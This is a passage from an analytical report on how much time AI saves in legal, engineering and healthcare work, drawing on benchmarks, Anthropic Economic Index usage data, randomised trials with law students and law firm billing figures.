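Legal work had the lowest success rate of all 22 families. This reverses Goldman's order, which put law at 44 percent, engineering at 37 and healthcare at 28. The two results are compatible because Goldman estimated how much of the work AI could attempt, while the MIT researchers tested how often it succeeds on tasks that passed their screening. Tasks such as examining a patient were screened out, so they can't lower healthcare's score.

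Multiplying the two percentages gives 22% for law, 20% for engineering and 18% for healthcare. The studies define tasks differently, so these products are not proper estimates, but they suggest that the three professions may differ less than Goldman's figures imply.

The table also understates current AI's success rates, because it combines results from old and new models, large and small. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, they expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

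They call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. It looks less extreme next to the GDPval results, where the best published score rose by 37 points between autumn 2025 and April 2026, compared with 8 to 10 points a year in the MIT data. The two tests measure different things, and developers may have paid particular attention to GDPval, but the MIT data end before the recent models appeared.

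### Whether longer tasks are harder

The study's title refers to two ways AI might take over work. In a "crashing wave", models fail at nearly all tasks above a certain length, and each improvement suddenly lets them do another group of tasks. In a "rising tide", success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, and models get better at short and long tasks at the same time.

Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. They fitted the equation

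log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(time by hand)

and estimated β at −0.27. If a model succeeds on 60 percent of one-hour tasks, this predicts 53 percent on ten-hour tasks. The slope they cite from the research group METR's software and research tasks, −1.08, would take the same model from 60 percent down to 34.

Architecture and engineering had one of the steeper slopes, at −0.34. Length made no detectable difference for legal and healthcare tasks, although 600 legal answers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In GDPval, however, win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily after that.

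The slope may be gentle partly because the answers were short. Seven hundred words can't contain everything an engineer produces in 21 hours, so workers may have judged a summary of the job. Mertens and colleagues argue that a word limit should hurt results most on the longer tasks and make the slope steeper. They also point out that 84 percent of answers were under 600 words. The models therefore rarely ran out of space, but their short answers may still have left out part of the job.

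The study also has no human answers for comparison. A manager would send back some human work too, and partners routinely edit junior lawyers' drafts, so the 49.8 percent figure for legal work doesn't mean a model is half as good as a lawyer.

### Longer jobs and whole projects

*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases in each of four jobs, including associate at a large law firm and primary care doctor. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with work by professional experts, published the index. Answers earn credit for each item they satisfy on a marking scheme, and GPT-5 did best, with 67.0 percent.

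Mercor's next test, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), was harder. It used 480 long tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and the models had to navigate files and several applications. In January 2026 the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0 percent of the tasks on the first attempt.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, including product design and architecture. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. Agents have become far more capable since then, so the figure is a starting point rather than a measure of current ability.

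Scores on these tests depend on both the difficulty of the work and the age of the models, so it is cleaner to compare one model's scores on different tests. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval but 46.9 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, according to OpenAI's July announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 53 percent on Agents' Last Exam.

Much of the gap comes from requiring every part of a job to be right. Suppose a project has 20 parts and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it completes the whole project is

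0.95²⁰ = 0.36

With partial credit, the same model would score 95 percent. In practice the parts aren't independent. For example, a wrong room height in an architect's first drawing can spoil every later drawing.

The standard for success also differs. A GDPval deliverable succeeds if an expert likes it at least as much as a fellow professional's, even if both have flaws, while a project fails if the client wouldn't accept it. Long jobs also test whether a model can sustain its work. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a model developer's report, says that GDPval emphasizes the quality of a finished product, while APEX-Agents emphasizes sustained work under strict completion criteria.

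Test designers can also choose how hard to make the work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a test covering 11 fields, including law and hardware design. They picked fields in which they expected the most advanced models to be worth paying for. The best model scored 12 percent in early November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month.

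AI may save a lot of time even if it completes few projects successfully. If a model gets 19 of a project's 20 parts right, the project fails, but a designer who finds and repairs the faulty part may still avoid most of the work. Project tests come closest to measuring what AI could do with nobody checking it, so they are a poor guide to hours saved but a better guide to whether a client could do without the professional.

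### Complete instructions and no client

GDPval's requests come with all the facts and files needed for the task already gathered. Experts rated 89 percent of the requests as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear as they would expect at work. But a practicing lawyer may spend the first hours finding out what the client wants and which documents exist.

OpenAI tested part of this by cutting the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Later models may do better, but OpenAI didn't report repeating the experiment in its 2026 announcements.

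GDPval also leaves out tasks that involve identifiable personal information, proprietary software, communication between people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. That excludes most work with real patient records and much work with confidential client files or specialised engineering software. The MIT study likewise put all the relevant information in the prompt and allowed no conversation.

The tests therefore mostly cover work done after the client interview, site visit or physical examination and before anyone acts on the result. If the stages outside the tests take half of a professional's week, a 57 percent time saving on the rest would free at most about 28 percent of the week.

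### Consistency and rare errors

A model that answers a question correctly once may not do so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 models each answered every question six times.

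The five most consistent models gave the right answer 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right on all four tries, which requires 16 correct answers. The average for the same five models was 85.8 percent. Gaps between models were also wider on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

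These percentages don't carry over to professional work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so the test is harder for models than ordinary simple questions are. People were inconsistent too, with one person working alone answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, and all four people who tried a question getting it right in only 63 percent of cases.

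The pattern of errors is more informative, because it bears on OpenAI's calculation of time saved. Besides the version with one attempt, Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens if the professional keeps asking until the model succeeds. The expected time is then

(M + R) ÷ w

which for GPT-5 is about 291 minutes, a saving of 28 percent instead of 11. This assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the first one.

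Kelly and colleagues' results show how asking a model again can fail. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its errors were independent, at least one of four tries would almost always be right, but this happened only 97.9 percent of the time because the model kept making the same mistakes. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole groups came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. A professional who rewrites the request after a failure may do better, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, but repeating the same request may only add another round of checking.

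Visual errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, which is a bigger concern for engineers reading drawings and doctors reading scans than for lawyers. The nine most consistent models answered every question correctly in 83 to 97 percent of the text-only question groups, and in 64 to 89 percent of the groups with images.

Average scores are even less informative about rare, serious errors. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they marked about 3 percent as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Those made up a little under 2 percent of all GPT-5's deliverables, and OpenAI's time formula does not include the harm such errors could cause. OpenAI did not report the same rating for the professionals' own work, so we don't know whether professionals make such errors less often.

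Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but a test of this size can't show that the errors have become rare enough to stop checking. Suppose a model produces one deliverable for each of the 220 tasks and none is catastrophic. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95 percent confidence, comes from

(1 − p)²²⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 1.4 percent, or about one deliverable in 74. With only the five tasks for lawyers, the same calculation gives 45 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a single catastrophic error.

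## Records of what professionals use AI for

The tests described so far use work that researchers selected, while AI companies' records show what work people bring to the models. Anthropic publishes the most detailed records in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series that matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (March 2026), by Anthropic researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, uses these records to give each occupation a score called observed exposure.

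The average occupation scores 8 percent. Legal occupations score about 20 percent as a group, and architecture and engineering about 4 percent. Both scores are far below the share of work in those fields that AI could in theory speed up.

### How Anthropic calculates observed exposure

The scores draw on Claude's traffic from August and November 2025 and cover 17,998 tasks. A task scores zero unless it passes two tests. It must appear at least 100 times in work-related use, which is about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, and the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* must count it as exposed, with or without added software. If it passes both, then

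task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share

The automated share is the fraction of uses in which Claude did the task with little input from the user. In the rest, Claude assisted a user who stayed involved. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimate of the share of time each task takes.

Take an invented lawyer who spends 30 percent of the week drafting, 20 percent on research and the rest on work that nobody brings to Claude. If lawyers use Claude only as an assistant in drafting, that task scores 0.5. If 60 percent of the research use is automated, research scores 0.8. The lawyer's score is

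(0.30 × 0.5) + (0.20 × 0.8) + (0.50 × 0) = 0.31

This doesn't mean that Claude does 31 percent of the lawyer's work. Steele and Cruz interpret a task's score as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling, but the formula doesn't count the times people did the task without Claude. Once a task has 100 uses, it counts the same whether one lawyer in a thousand uses Claude for it or all of them do. Observed exposure therefore doesn't measure the fraction of cases in which a worker uses AI, which is the middle term of the identity for hours saved.

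The fixed threshold also makes tasks in small occupations less likely to count. Suppose one worker in 5,000 uses Claude once for a certain task during the sample period. An occupation with a million workers would produce 200 uses, enough for the task to count, but one with 50,000 workers would produce only 10, and the task would score zero. Engineering has many small specialties with their own tasks, so this probably lowers its score.

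Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match had a score above zero. According to Wan and colleagues, the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index used a lower threshold and published usage for the 17.2 percent of tasks that had at least 15 conversations or five separate accounts.

### Law, engineering and healthcare

The scores for the broad occupational groups come from a chart in the March report, and Yanatma (2026) gives many of them as numbers in *How AI will reshape work*. The engineering figure follows from Yanatma's statement that observed exposure is 5 percent of the theoretical level. Healthcare practitioners probably score below 18.2 percent, because that is the lowest score on Yanatma's list of groups with relatively high observed exposure, and they aren't on the list.

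| Group | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure | Observed as a share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94.3% | 35.8% | 38% |
| Legal | 89% | 20.4% | 23% |
| Architecture and engineering | 84.8% | About 4% | 5% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 59.9% | Probably below 18% | Probably below 30% |

These figures may be off by a few points. For computer and mathematical work, Anthropic's own text gives 33 percent, not 35.8.

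The gap also looks wider than it should, partly because of how Anthropic draws the theoretical level. Anthropic labels it β, the score from *GPTs are GPTs* that gives half credit to tasks needing added software. But Mouchel and colleagues calculate an average β of 49 percent for legal occupations, so the 89 percent figure probably gives full credit to tasks that need added software.

Observed exposure counts assisted use at half weight. If people used Claude for every legal task in the 89 percent but always stayed involved, the group would score 44.5 percent. A score of 20.4 percent therefore means that tasks with enough Claude use to be counted fill between 20 percent of legal working time, if all the use is automated, and 41 percent, if all of it is assisted. For engineering, the range is about 4 to 8 percent.

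None of these scores is for lawyers, doctors or civil engineers alone. Computer programmers have the highest score of any single occupation, at 75 percent according to Anthropic and 73 percent according to Steele and Cruz. Medical record specialists score 66.7 percent, but that is weak evidence about doctors. Anthropic never saw Claude perform the task of authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacists, which is classed as fully exposed in the 2023 ratings. To use Claude for this, a doctor's office would have to connect the model to its prescribing system and decide who is responsible for the refill.

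The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 forecast of job growth over the following decade is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. This is a small difference, about 1.2 points over ten years for an occupation at the legal group's average. Theoretical exposure alone shows no such relation. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though their method would probably miss a difference of less than about one percentage point. Workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, but this result is barely statistically significant.

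### Parts of tasks, and other people's tasks

A conversation about part of a task counts as using AI for the whole task. Suppose a lawyer asks Claude to tidy the wording of ten questions before questioning a witness for three hours. If Anthropic's software matches the conversation to questioning witnesses, the conversation adds to the count for that task, even though the lawyer still does almost all of it in person.

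People often use Claude for tasks that Mouchel and colleagues' index rates as not exposed, meaning that AI could not halve the time they take. Of 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, 304 have this rating in the version of the index adjusted to match Claude's records, and 159 have it in the unadjusted version. Most of the 304 involve some drafting or record-keeping, but another part of the work takes the most time. Some of these ratings may be wrong, but a person can also find Claude useful for a task without saving half the time.

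The records also don't show users' occupations. Anthropic matches each conversation to the occupation that normally does the task, so a shop owner who drafts a lease with Claude adds to the legal total. Among survey respondents in Anthropic (2026), the June edition of the Economic Index, 23 percent were managers, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions.

Clients' use of AI may affect professionals' hours more than professionals' own use does. If a shop owner no longer needs a lawyer for a lease, the lawyer loses billable hours that no study of lawyers' own AI use would find. In the same survey, 27 percent of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Anthropic doesn't break that figure down by type of service, and some of those respondents might have gone without the service rather than paid for it.

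Anthropic's records also leave out other kinds of professional use. Mouchel and colleagues note that Claude's records may understate legal use because many lawyers work through specialised legal services. Use of clinical products that run on other companies' models is also missing. If a firm forbids AI, low use there reflects the rule, not the technology's limits. If a lawyer breaks the rule by using a personal Claude account, that use does appear in the records, though probably not in a survey run by the firm.

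Records from other companies help because each product attracts different users. A 2025 Microsoft study by Tomlinson and colleagues matched conversations with the company's Bing Copilot assistant to the work activities of different occupations. It also sorted O*NET tasks into physical and non-physical ones, and Mouchel and colleagues used that sorting to test their index on something other than Claude's records. Steele and Cruz combined Claude's records with ChatGPT's because the two showed different patterns of use. But records from more companies still don't show how often people did the work without AI.

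### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Observed exposure leaves out how much time each use saves. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory tried to estimate this in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user took with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI and that AI cut the time by about 80 percent.

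Legal tasks were among the longest, averaging 1.8 hours, and would have cost $119 in wages, or about $66 an hour. Clients pay far more than that. Clio lists an average rate of $391 an hour for lawyers in California, so 1.8 hours would cost a client there about $704.

Claude estimated a saving of 90 percent for healthcare assistance but only 20 percent for checking diagnostic images, probably because experts already check these quickly. The nearest figures for engineering are a saving of 56 percent on hardware problems and an average cost of $82 for computer and mathematical tasks.

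Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how long 1,000 software tasks took, using only their titles and descriptions. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The test covered only software and only the time without AI. Claude also guessed too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, so the actual gap in time between legal tasks and short clerical ones may be larger than the gap between their averages.

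The estimate of time with AI is the weaker one. Anthropic told Claude to allow for the user's reading, reviewing and some work outside the conversation, but the transcript doesn't show what the user does afterwards. A lawyer may spend another hour checking citations, or throw the draft away. Anthropic acknowledges that its method can't account for time spent after the conversation.

Checking AI's work can take up much of the time it saves. If AI saves 80 percent on a legal task of 1.8 hours, the lawyer spends about 22 minutes instead of 108. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts' reviews took 27 percent as long as doing the task by hand. Here that would add 29 minutes, for a total of 51, and reduce the saving to 53 percent. With an hour of checking, the saving drops to 24 percent, and with 86 minutes it disappears. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings than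 it did, including 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in one case a loss of time. Some of those trials used older models.

The 80 percent figure also applies only to work that people chose to bring to Claude, presumably because they expected it to help. Some of that work might never have been done without AI, in which case AI saved no time. The sample came from Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, so it doesn't include the accounts that firms buy for their staff.

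Tamkin and McCrory estimated the effect on the whole economy by assuming that everyone would adopt current models within ten years and that there would be no saving on tasks missing from their sample. Output per hour would then grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year, which compounds to about 20 percent over ten years. The saving of 80 percent per conversation therefore becomes a saving of about 16 percent of all hours for the same output, even before any correction for checking. Healthcare contributes little to the total because few of its tasks appear in Claude's conversations.

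### What surveys add

Surveys can reach users of any AI product, as well as people who use none. According to figures Steele and Cruz cite, 21 percent of American workers in 2025 said they used AI for at least some of their work. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (September 2026) introduces two indexes based on survey data, one for occupations and one for job tasks. It describes adoption of AI at work as "widespread but shallow".

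Estimating how many hours of work AI affects requires knowing both how many professionals use it and how much of their work they use it for. If 80 percent of lawyers use AI, but each for only a tenth of the work it could help with, it reaches 8 percent of that work. It reaches 10 percent if only 20 percent of lawyers use it but each does so for half of that work. Counting only the lawyers who use AI would make its use look four times as high in the first case, even though it reaches less of the work.

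Surveys can be inaccurate too, because people may not remember how often they used AI or may not want to admit using it. Someone who opens a chatbot every day may also overestimate how much of the week's work they used it for.

### Whether the gap narrowed in 2026

The June edition of the Economic Index did not recalculate observed exposure, so the scores for law, engineering and healthcare still describe late 2025. It added a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, who answered questions about their jobs and agreed to have their answers linked to their usage. They reported that AI could do more of their work entirely on its own than their occupations' observed exposure suggests, but less than theoretical exposure suggests. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

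This is weak evidence that the gap has narrowed. The survey asked people what AI could do, not how often they used it for that work, and enthusiastic users were more likely to be in the sample. About 30 percent of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of work AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did, so the results may not apply to senior lawyers or doctors.

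There is better evidence that people are handing over larger pieces of work. In June Anthropic reported that Claude sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks in which the model works as an agent, and that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI. Producing a blog post or article typically took 13 exchanges in ordinary chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, but only one user request in Claude Code, its programming agent. The trend had not been steady. In November 2025, Anthropic found that assisted use had risen by 5 points to 52 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, while automated use had fallen to 45 percent. A shift like that lowers observed exposure even if people use Claude just as much.

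The rapid rise in GDPval scores suggests that AI's potential has also grown. Anthropic's theoretical scores don't reflect this because they still rest on ratings from 2023. Use would have had to grow very fast to keep up, and the St. Louis Fed described take-up as shallow in September. This makes it more likely that the gap between use and real potential stayed wide in 2026, and it may have grown.

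Anthropic's own staff are an exception. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, counting only agents that staff used interactively. The company was writing more code per person and processing more contracts. But even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff had begun building tools to monitor the agents instead. A company that makes AI can leave some of that output unread more easily than a lawyer or engineer who has to sign it.

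## Time saved in legal practice

In several randomised trials, mostly with law students, researchers timed people on the same assignment with and without AI. On most assignments, AI cut the time by between 12 and 37 percent. Researchers have to time people directly because AI companies' records can show that a lawyer asked for a draft, but not how long the lawyer then spent correcting it.

### Trials with law students

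Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the earliest of these trials in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They gave 59 University of Minnesota students about two hours of training videos on GPT-4 and four assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work. Each student used GPT-4 for two assignments and no AI for the other two. The students recorded their own time, but they earned a flat fee, so working slowly would not have earned them more. They were told to stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervising lawyer.

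GPT-4 cut the average time for a house-painting contract from 70 to 48 minutes (32 percent), a court complaint from 161 to 122 (24 percent), a page of an employee handbook from 37 to 29 (21 percent) and a client memo from 244 to 216 (12 percent). The total for all four fell from 512 to 415 minutes, or 19 percent. Remus and Levy used the same percentage for routine legal work, but they took it from a bank's cheque department, so the match is a coincidence. Grades hardly changed, and only the contracts' grades improved by a statistically significant amount.

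Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested newer tools with 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan. The students did six assignments, some without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, and some with Vincent AI, a legal product that bases its answers on sources it looks up. Students finished five of the six assignments faster with AI, saving 12 to 28 percent of the time with o1-preview and 14 to 37 percent with Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). This time the quality of the work also improved on four of the six, though the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The assignments done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, or material the AI had made up, and those done with Vincent contained 3. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, while OpenAI and Vincent's owner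 supplied free access but no money.

The published abstract also reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent, which are not the same as time savings. Even a 37 percent cut in time lets a person do only 59 percent more work in an hour (1 ÷ 0.63 = 1.59), so the larger gains must include something besides speed, presumably quality.

In April 2026 Nicholas Bednar and three Minnesota colleagues, including Schwarcz, published a trial of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 100 students. The students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar subject and write a memo on the rule those sources established, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that AI improved the memos' quality by 50 to 70 percent. Students took an average of 61 minutes with AI and 70 without, a saving of 13 percent,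 according to a reader's exchange with one of the researchers on Leiter Reports (2026). The time limit probably cut short some students working without AI, so the saving might have been larger without it.

Later in the same trial, all the students had 20 minutes to revise another memo with Gemini. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. A lawyer who uses AI to revise a finished brief may therefore spend extra time and make it worse.

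Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool built for one court task, reviewing default judgments. These are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit, and a court should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In a trial with 66 law students, those using the tool checked each requirement 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurately on average. The tool cites the passages behind each recommendation, which makes its recommendations quicker to check.

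The time saved also depends on the kind of help AI gives. In an earlier experiment with 206 law students, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues found that AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time students took by 30 percent (*Building a Better Lawyer*). Worledge and colleagues point out that AI summaries of the same complaints saved no time.

| Trial | Students | AI | Time saved | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
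| Choi and colleagues | 59 | GPT-4 | 12–32% | Little change |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 | o1-preview | 12–28% on five of six tasks | 10–28% better on four |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 | Vincent AI | 14–37% on five of six tasks | 8–15% better on four |
| Bednar and colleagues | About 100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 50–70% better |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 | Purpose-built tool | 26% | 6% more accurate |

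People saved about as much time with Gemini 2.5 Pro as with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved more. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only rough. A better draft may save little extra time because most of the remaining time goes on the person's own reading, deciding and revising. None of these trials gave an AI agent a whole assignment, and current models are much stronger than the ones tested, so AI could probably save more time now.

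### When a better review takes more hours

The court study also shows that AI could save time on each case without reducing anyone's hours. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on average checking a request for default judgment. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented it altogether. Their research assistants needed 14.1 minutes to apply the guidelines to a case.

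The court's staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, which takes 2,000 hours at the court's pace and would take 7,050 at the research assistants' pace. If AI cut the time for the careful review by 26 percent, that review would still take about 5,200 hours. The court would make fewer mistakes but would need more than twice its current staff time, unless it kept the quick review and used AI only to speed that up.

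### From students to practising lawyers

Evidence on practising lawyers is thinner. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Tan and colleagues in which four software lawyers saved a lot of time, but the test did not measure changes in accuracy. The law firm Ashurst ran trials with 411 partners, lawyers and staff between November 2023 and March 2024. City A.M.'s *Landmark report reveals GenAI's time-saving impact on legal work* puts the time savings at 80 percent on drafting UK corporate filings, 59 percent on industry research reports and 45 percent on first drafts of legal briefings. A saving on a first draft is smaller as a share of the whole job, because someone still has to check and finish the draft.

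Results from law students may predict lawyers' time savings better than improvements in the quality of their work. Choi and colleagues found that the weakest students gained the most in quality, but that slow and fast students saved about the same amount of time. However, experienced lawyers often start from an old contract or template, which leaves less time to save.

The trials also measure only the time until the student hands in the work. At a firm, a senior lawyer would then review it. If a memo written with AI takes longer to check, the extra review time offsets part of the junior's saving, and the senior lawyer's time costs more.

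The trial results can be combined with the invoice data from 2012 to 2015. At the largest firms, document review and other tasks that are largely reading and writing took up 55 percent of billed hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time on all of that work, the total saving is

0.55 × 0.25 = 0.14

or 14 percent of billed hours. If lawyers use AI for only half of that work, it is 7 percent. Both figures assume that savings on short assignments carry over to long cases, which nobody has tested. They are far below Clio's 74 percent. To reach even 30 percent in this way, AI would have to save more than half the time on every reading and writing task.

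### Legal products against lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared legal AI products with lawyers working without generative AI. Its February 2025 report covered seven tasks and included Harvey, CoCounsel, Vincent AI and Oliver. Law firms supplied more than 500 examples of real work, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), and the lawyers thought they were handling ordinary client requests. The lawyers came from Cognia Law, a legal services company, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

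The AI products did better than the lawyers at analysing documents and extracting information from them, but worse at redlining (marking changes to a contract), where the lawyers scored 79.7 percent, according to Xira. The lawyers also did better at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, scoring 70.1 percent against 55.2 percent for Oliver, the only product entered. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), this task takes several steps of searching and deciding, which AI agents have become much better at since.

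In October 2025 Vals published a 200-question test of legal research. The test marked answers on whether they were correct, cited valid sources and were fit to send to a client. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT all outscored the lawyers and finished within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Scott (2025) reports in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* that lawyers still did better on questions that needed more nuance.

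Vendors can choose whether the public sees their scores, which probably makes the published results look better. LexisNexis withdrew from the February test, citing timing. At least one major vendor took part in the October test but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vendors also run their own tests. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), a Thomson Reuters executive describes a test in which lawyers reviewed the company's CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks. Thomson Reuters developed both the product and the test, so the results deserve less weight than independent ones.

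In the February report, the AI products were between 6 and 80 times faster than the lawyers. As with GPT-5's speed on GDPval, the need to check answers limits how much time this saves. If a question takes a lawyer an hour and checking an AI answer takes 30 minutes, an AI that is six times faster saves 33 percent of the time, and one that is 80 times faster saves 49 percent.

### What lawyers expect and report

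For several years, Thomson Reuters has asked professionals how much time they expect AI to save. The table converts their answers, and those from a 2026 survey of AI users, into shares of a 40-hour week. The same shares apply to a working year if the saving continues every week.

| Answer | Hours a week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 forecast for the next year | 4 | 10% |
| 2024 forecast for five years ahead | 12 | 30% |
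| UK lawyers' 2024 forecast for the first year | 3 | 7.5% |
| 2025 forecast | 5 | 12.5% |
| 38% of AI users in the 2026 survey | 1 to 5 | 2.5% to 12.5% |
| 14% of AI users in the 2026 survey | 6 to 10 | 15% to 25% |

The general 2024 forecasts come from insideHPC's *AI Set to Save Professionals 12 Hours Per Week by 2029* (2024), and the British one comes from New Law Journal's *Lawyers predict increased time saving with AI* (2024). Croft's *AI to free up 240 hours per year for lawyers, report says* (2025) gives the 2025 forecast as 240 hours a year. Many lawyers work more than 40 hours a week, so the hours saved are a smaller share of their time. For example, five hours is 10 percent of a 50-hour week.

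If everyone in the 2026 survey saved the midpoint of the range they chose, and users outside those two groups saved nothing, the average would be

(0.38 × 3) + (0.14 × 8) = 2.3 hours

or about 6 percent of a 40-hour week. It would be higher if some of the others saved more than ten hours.

Thomson Reuters did not repeat the forecast among the key findings of its *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026). It reports that 74 percent of professionals use AI several times a week. Steve Hasker, the company's chief executive, writes in the foreword that the expected improvements in quality, speed and efficiency "have not yet materialized", and blames organisations that did not change how they work. Bad Faith's *AI ROI More Than a Feeling* points out that the company's other 2026 report on AI also omits the 240-hour forecast. In that report, only 18 percent of organisations measured the return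 on their AI spending, while 42 percent did not and 40 percent of respondents didn't know whether theirs did.

Forecasts like these mainly show what people believe about AI. Thomson Reuters sells AI to lawyers, so it benefits from high numbers. In 2024, it forecast that AI would save a US lawyer time worth nearly $100,000 a year. That is about $500 an hour for 200 hours, and it assumes the lawyer can bill clients for all of them.

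Reports of past savings can also be wrong, because few people time themselves and it is easy to remember a draft that appeared in a minute but forget the half hour spent correcting it. However, the students in the 2023 trial correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 helped most, so people may be better at judging where AI saves time than how much it saves. A Deloitte survey of 25,000 UK employees found that most use AI at work but see very small gains, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026).

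### Hours, headcount and rates at law firms

Hours billed per lawyer have barely changed. They would have fallen sharply if AI were already saving a tenth of lawyers' hours and firms had not found new work. The table shows changes from the same quarter a year earlier, from Thomson Reuters' *Q3 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025), *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) and *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026). The published summary does not give the number of lawyers, which is calculated here by dividing total hours by hours per lawyer.

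| Quarter | Total hours | Hours per lawyer | Number of lawyers (implied) | Hourly rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | +3.9% | +0.4% | +3.5% | +7.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +3.3% | +0.4% | +2.9% | +7.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +2.7% | −0.4% | +3.1% | +7.0% |

Thomson Reuters uses "productivity" to mean hours per lawyer, so a firm that used AI to finish the same cases in fewer hours would appear less productive. The drop in early 2026 is too small to be a sign of such time savings, since it amounts to six hours a year for a lawyer who bills 1,500.

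In the second quarter of 2026, demand for law firms' work was on course for its strongest year since 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *LFFI Q2 2026*. Hours per lawyer rose at the largest 200 firms and fell at midsize ones. Associates and non-equity partners took on most of the extra work, while equity partners, who own the firms, worked less. If AI were mainly replacing junior lawyers at these firms, work would be more likely to shift from associates to equity partners.

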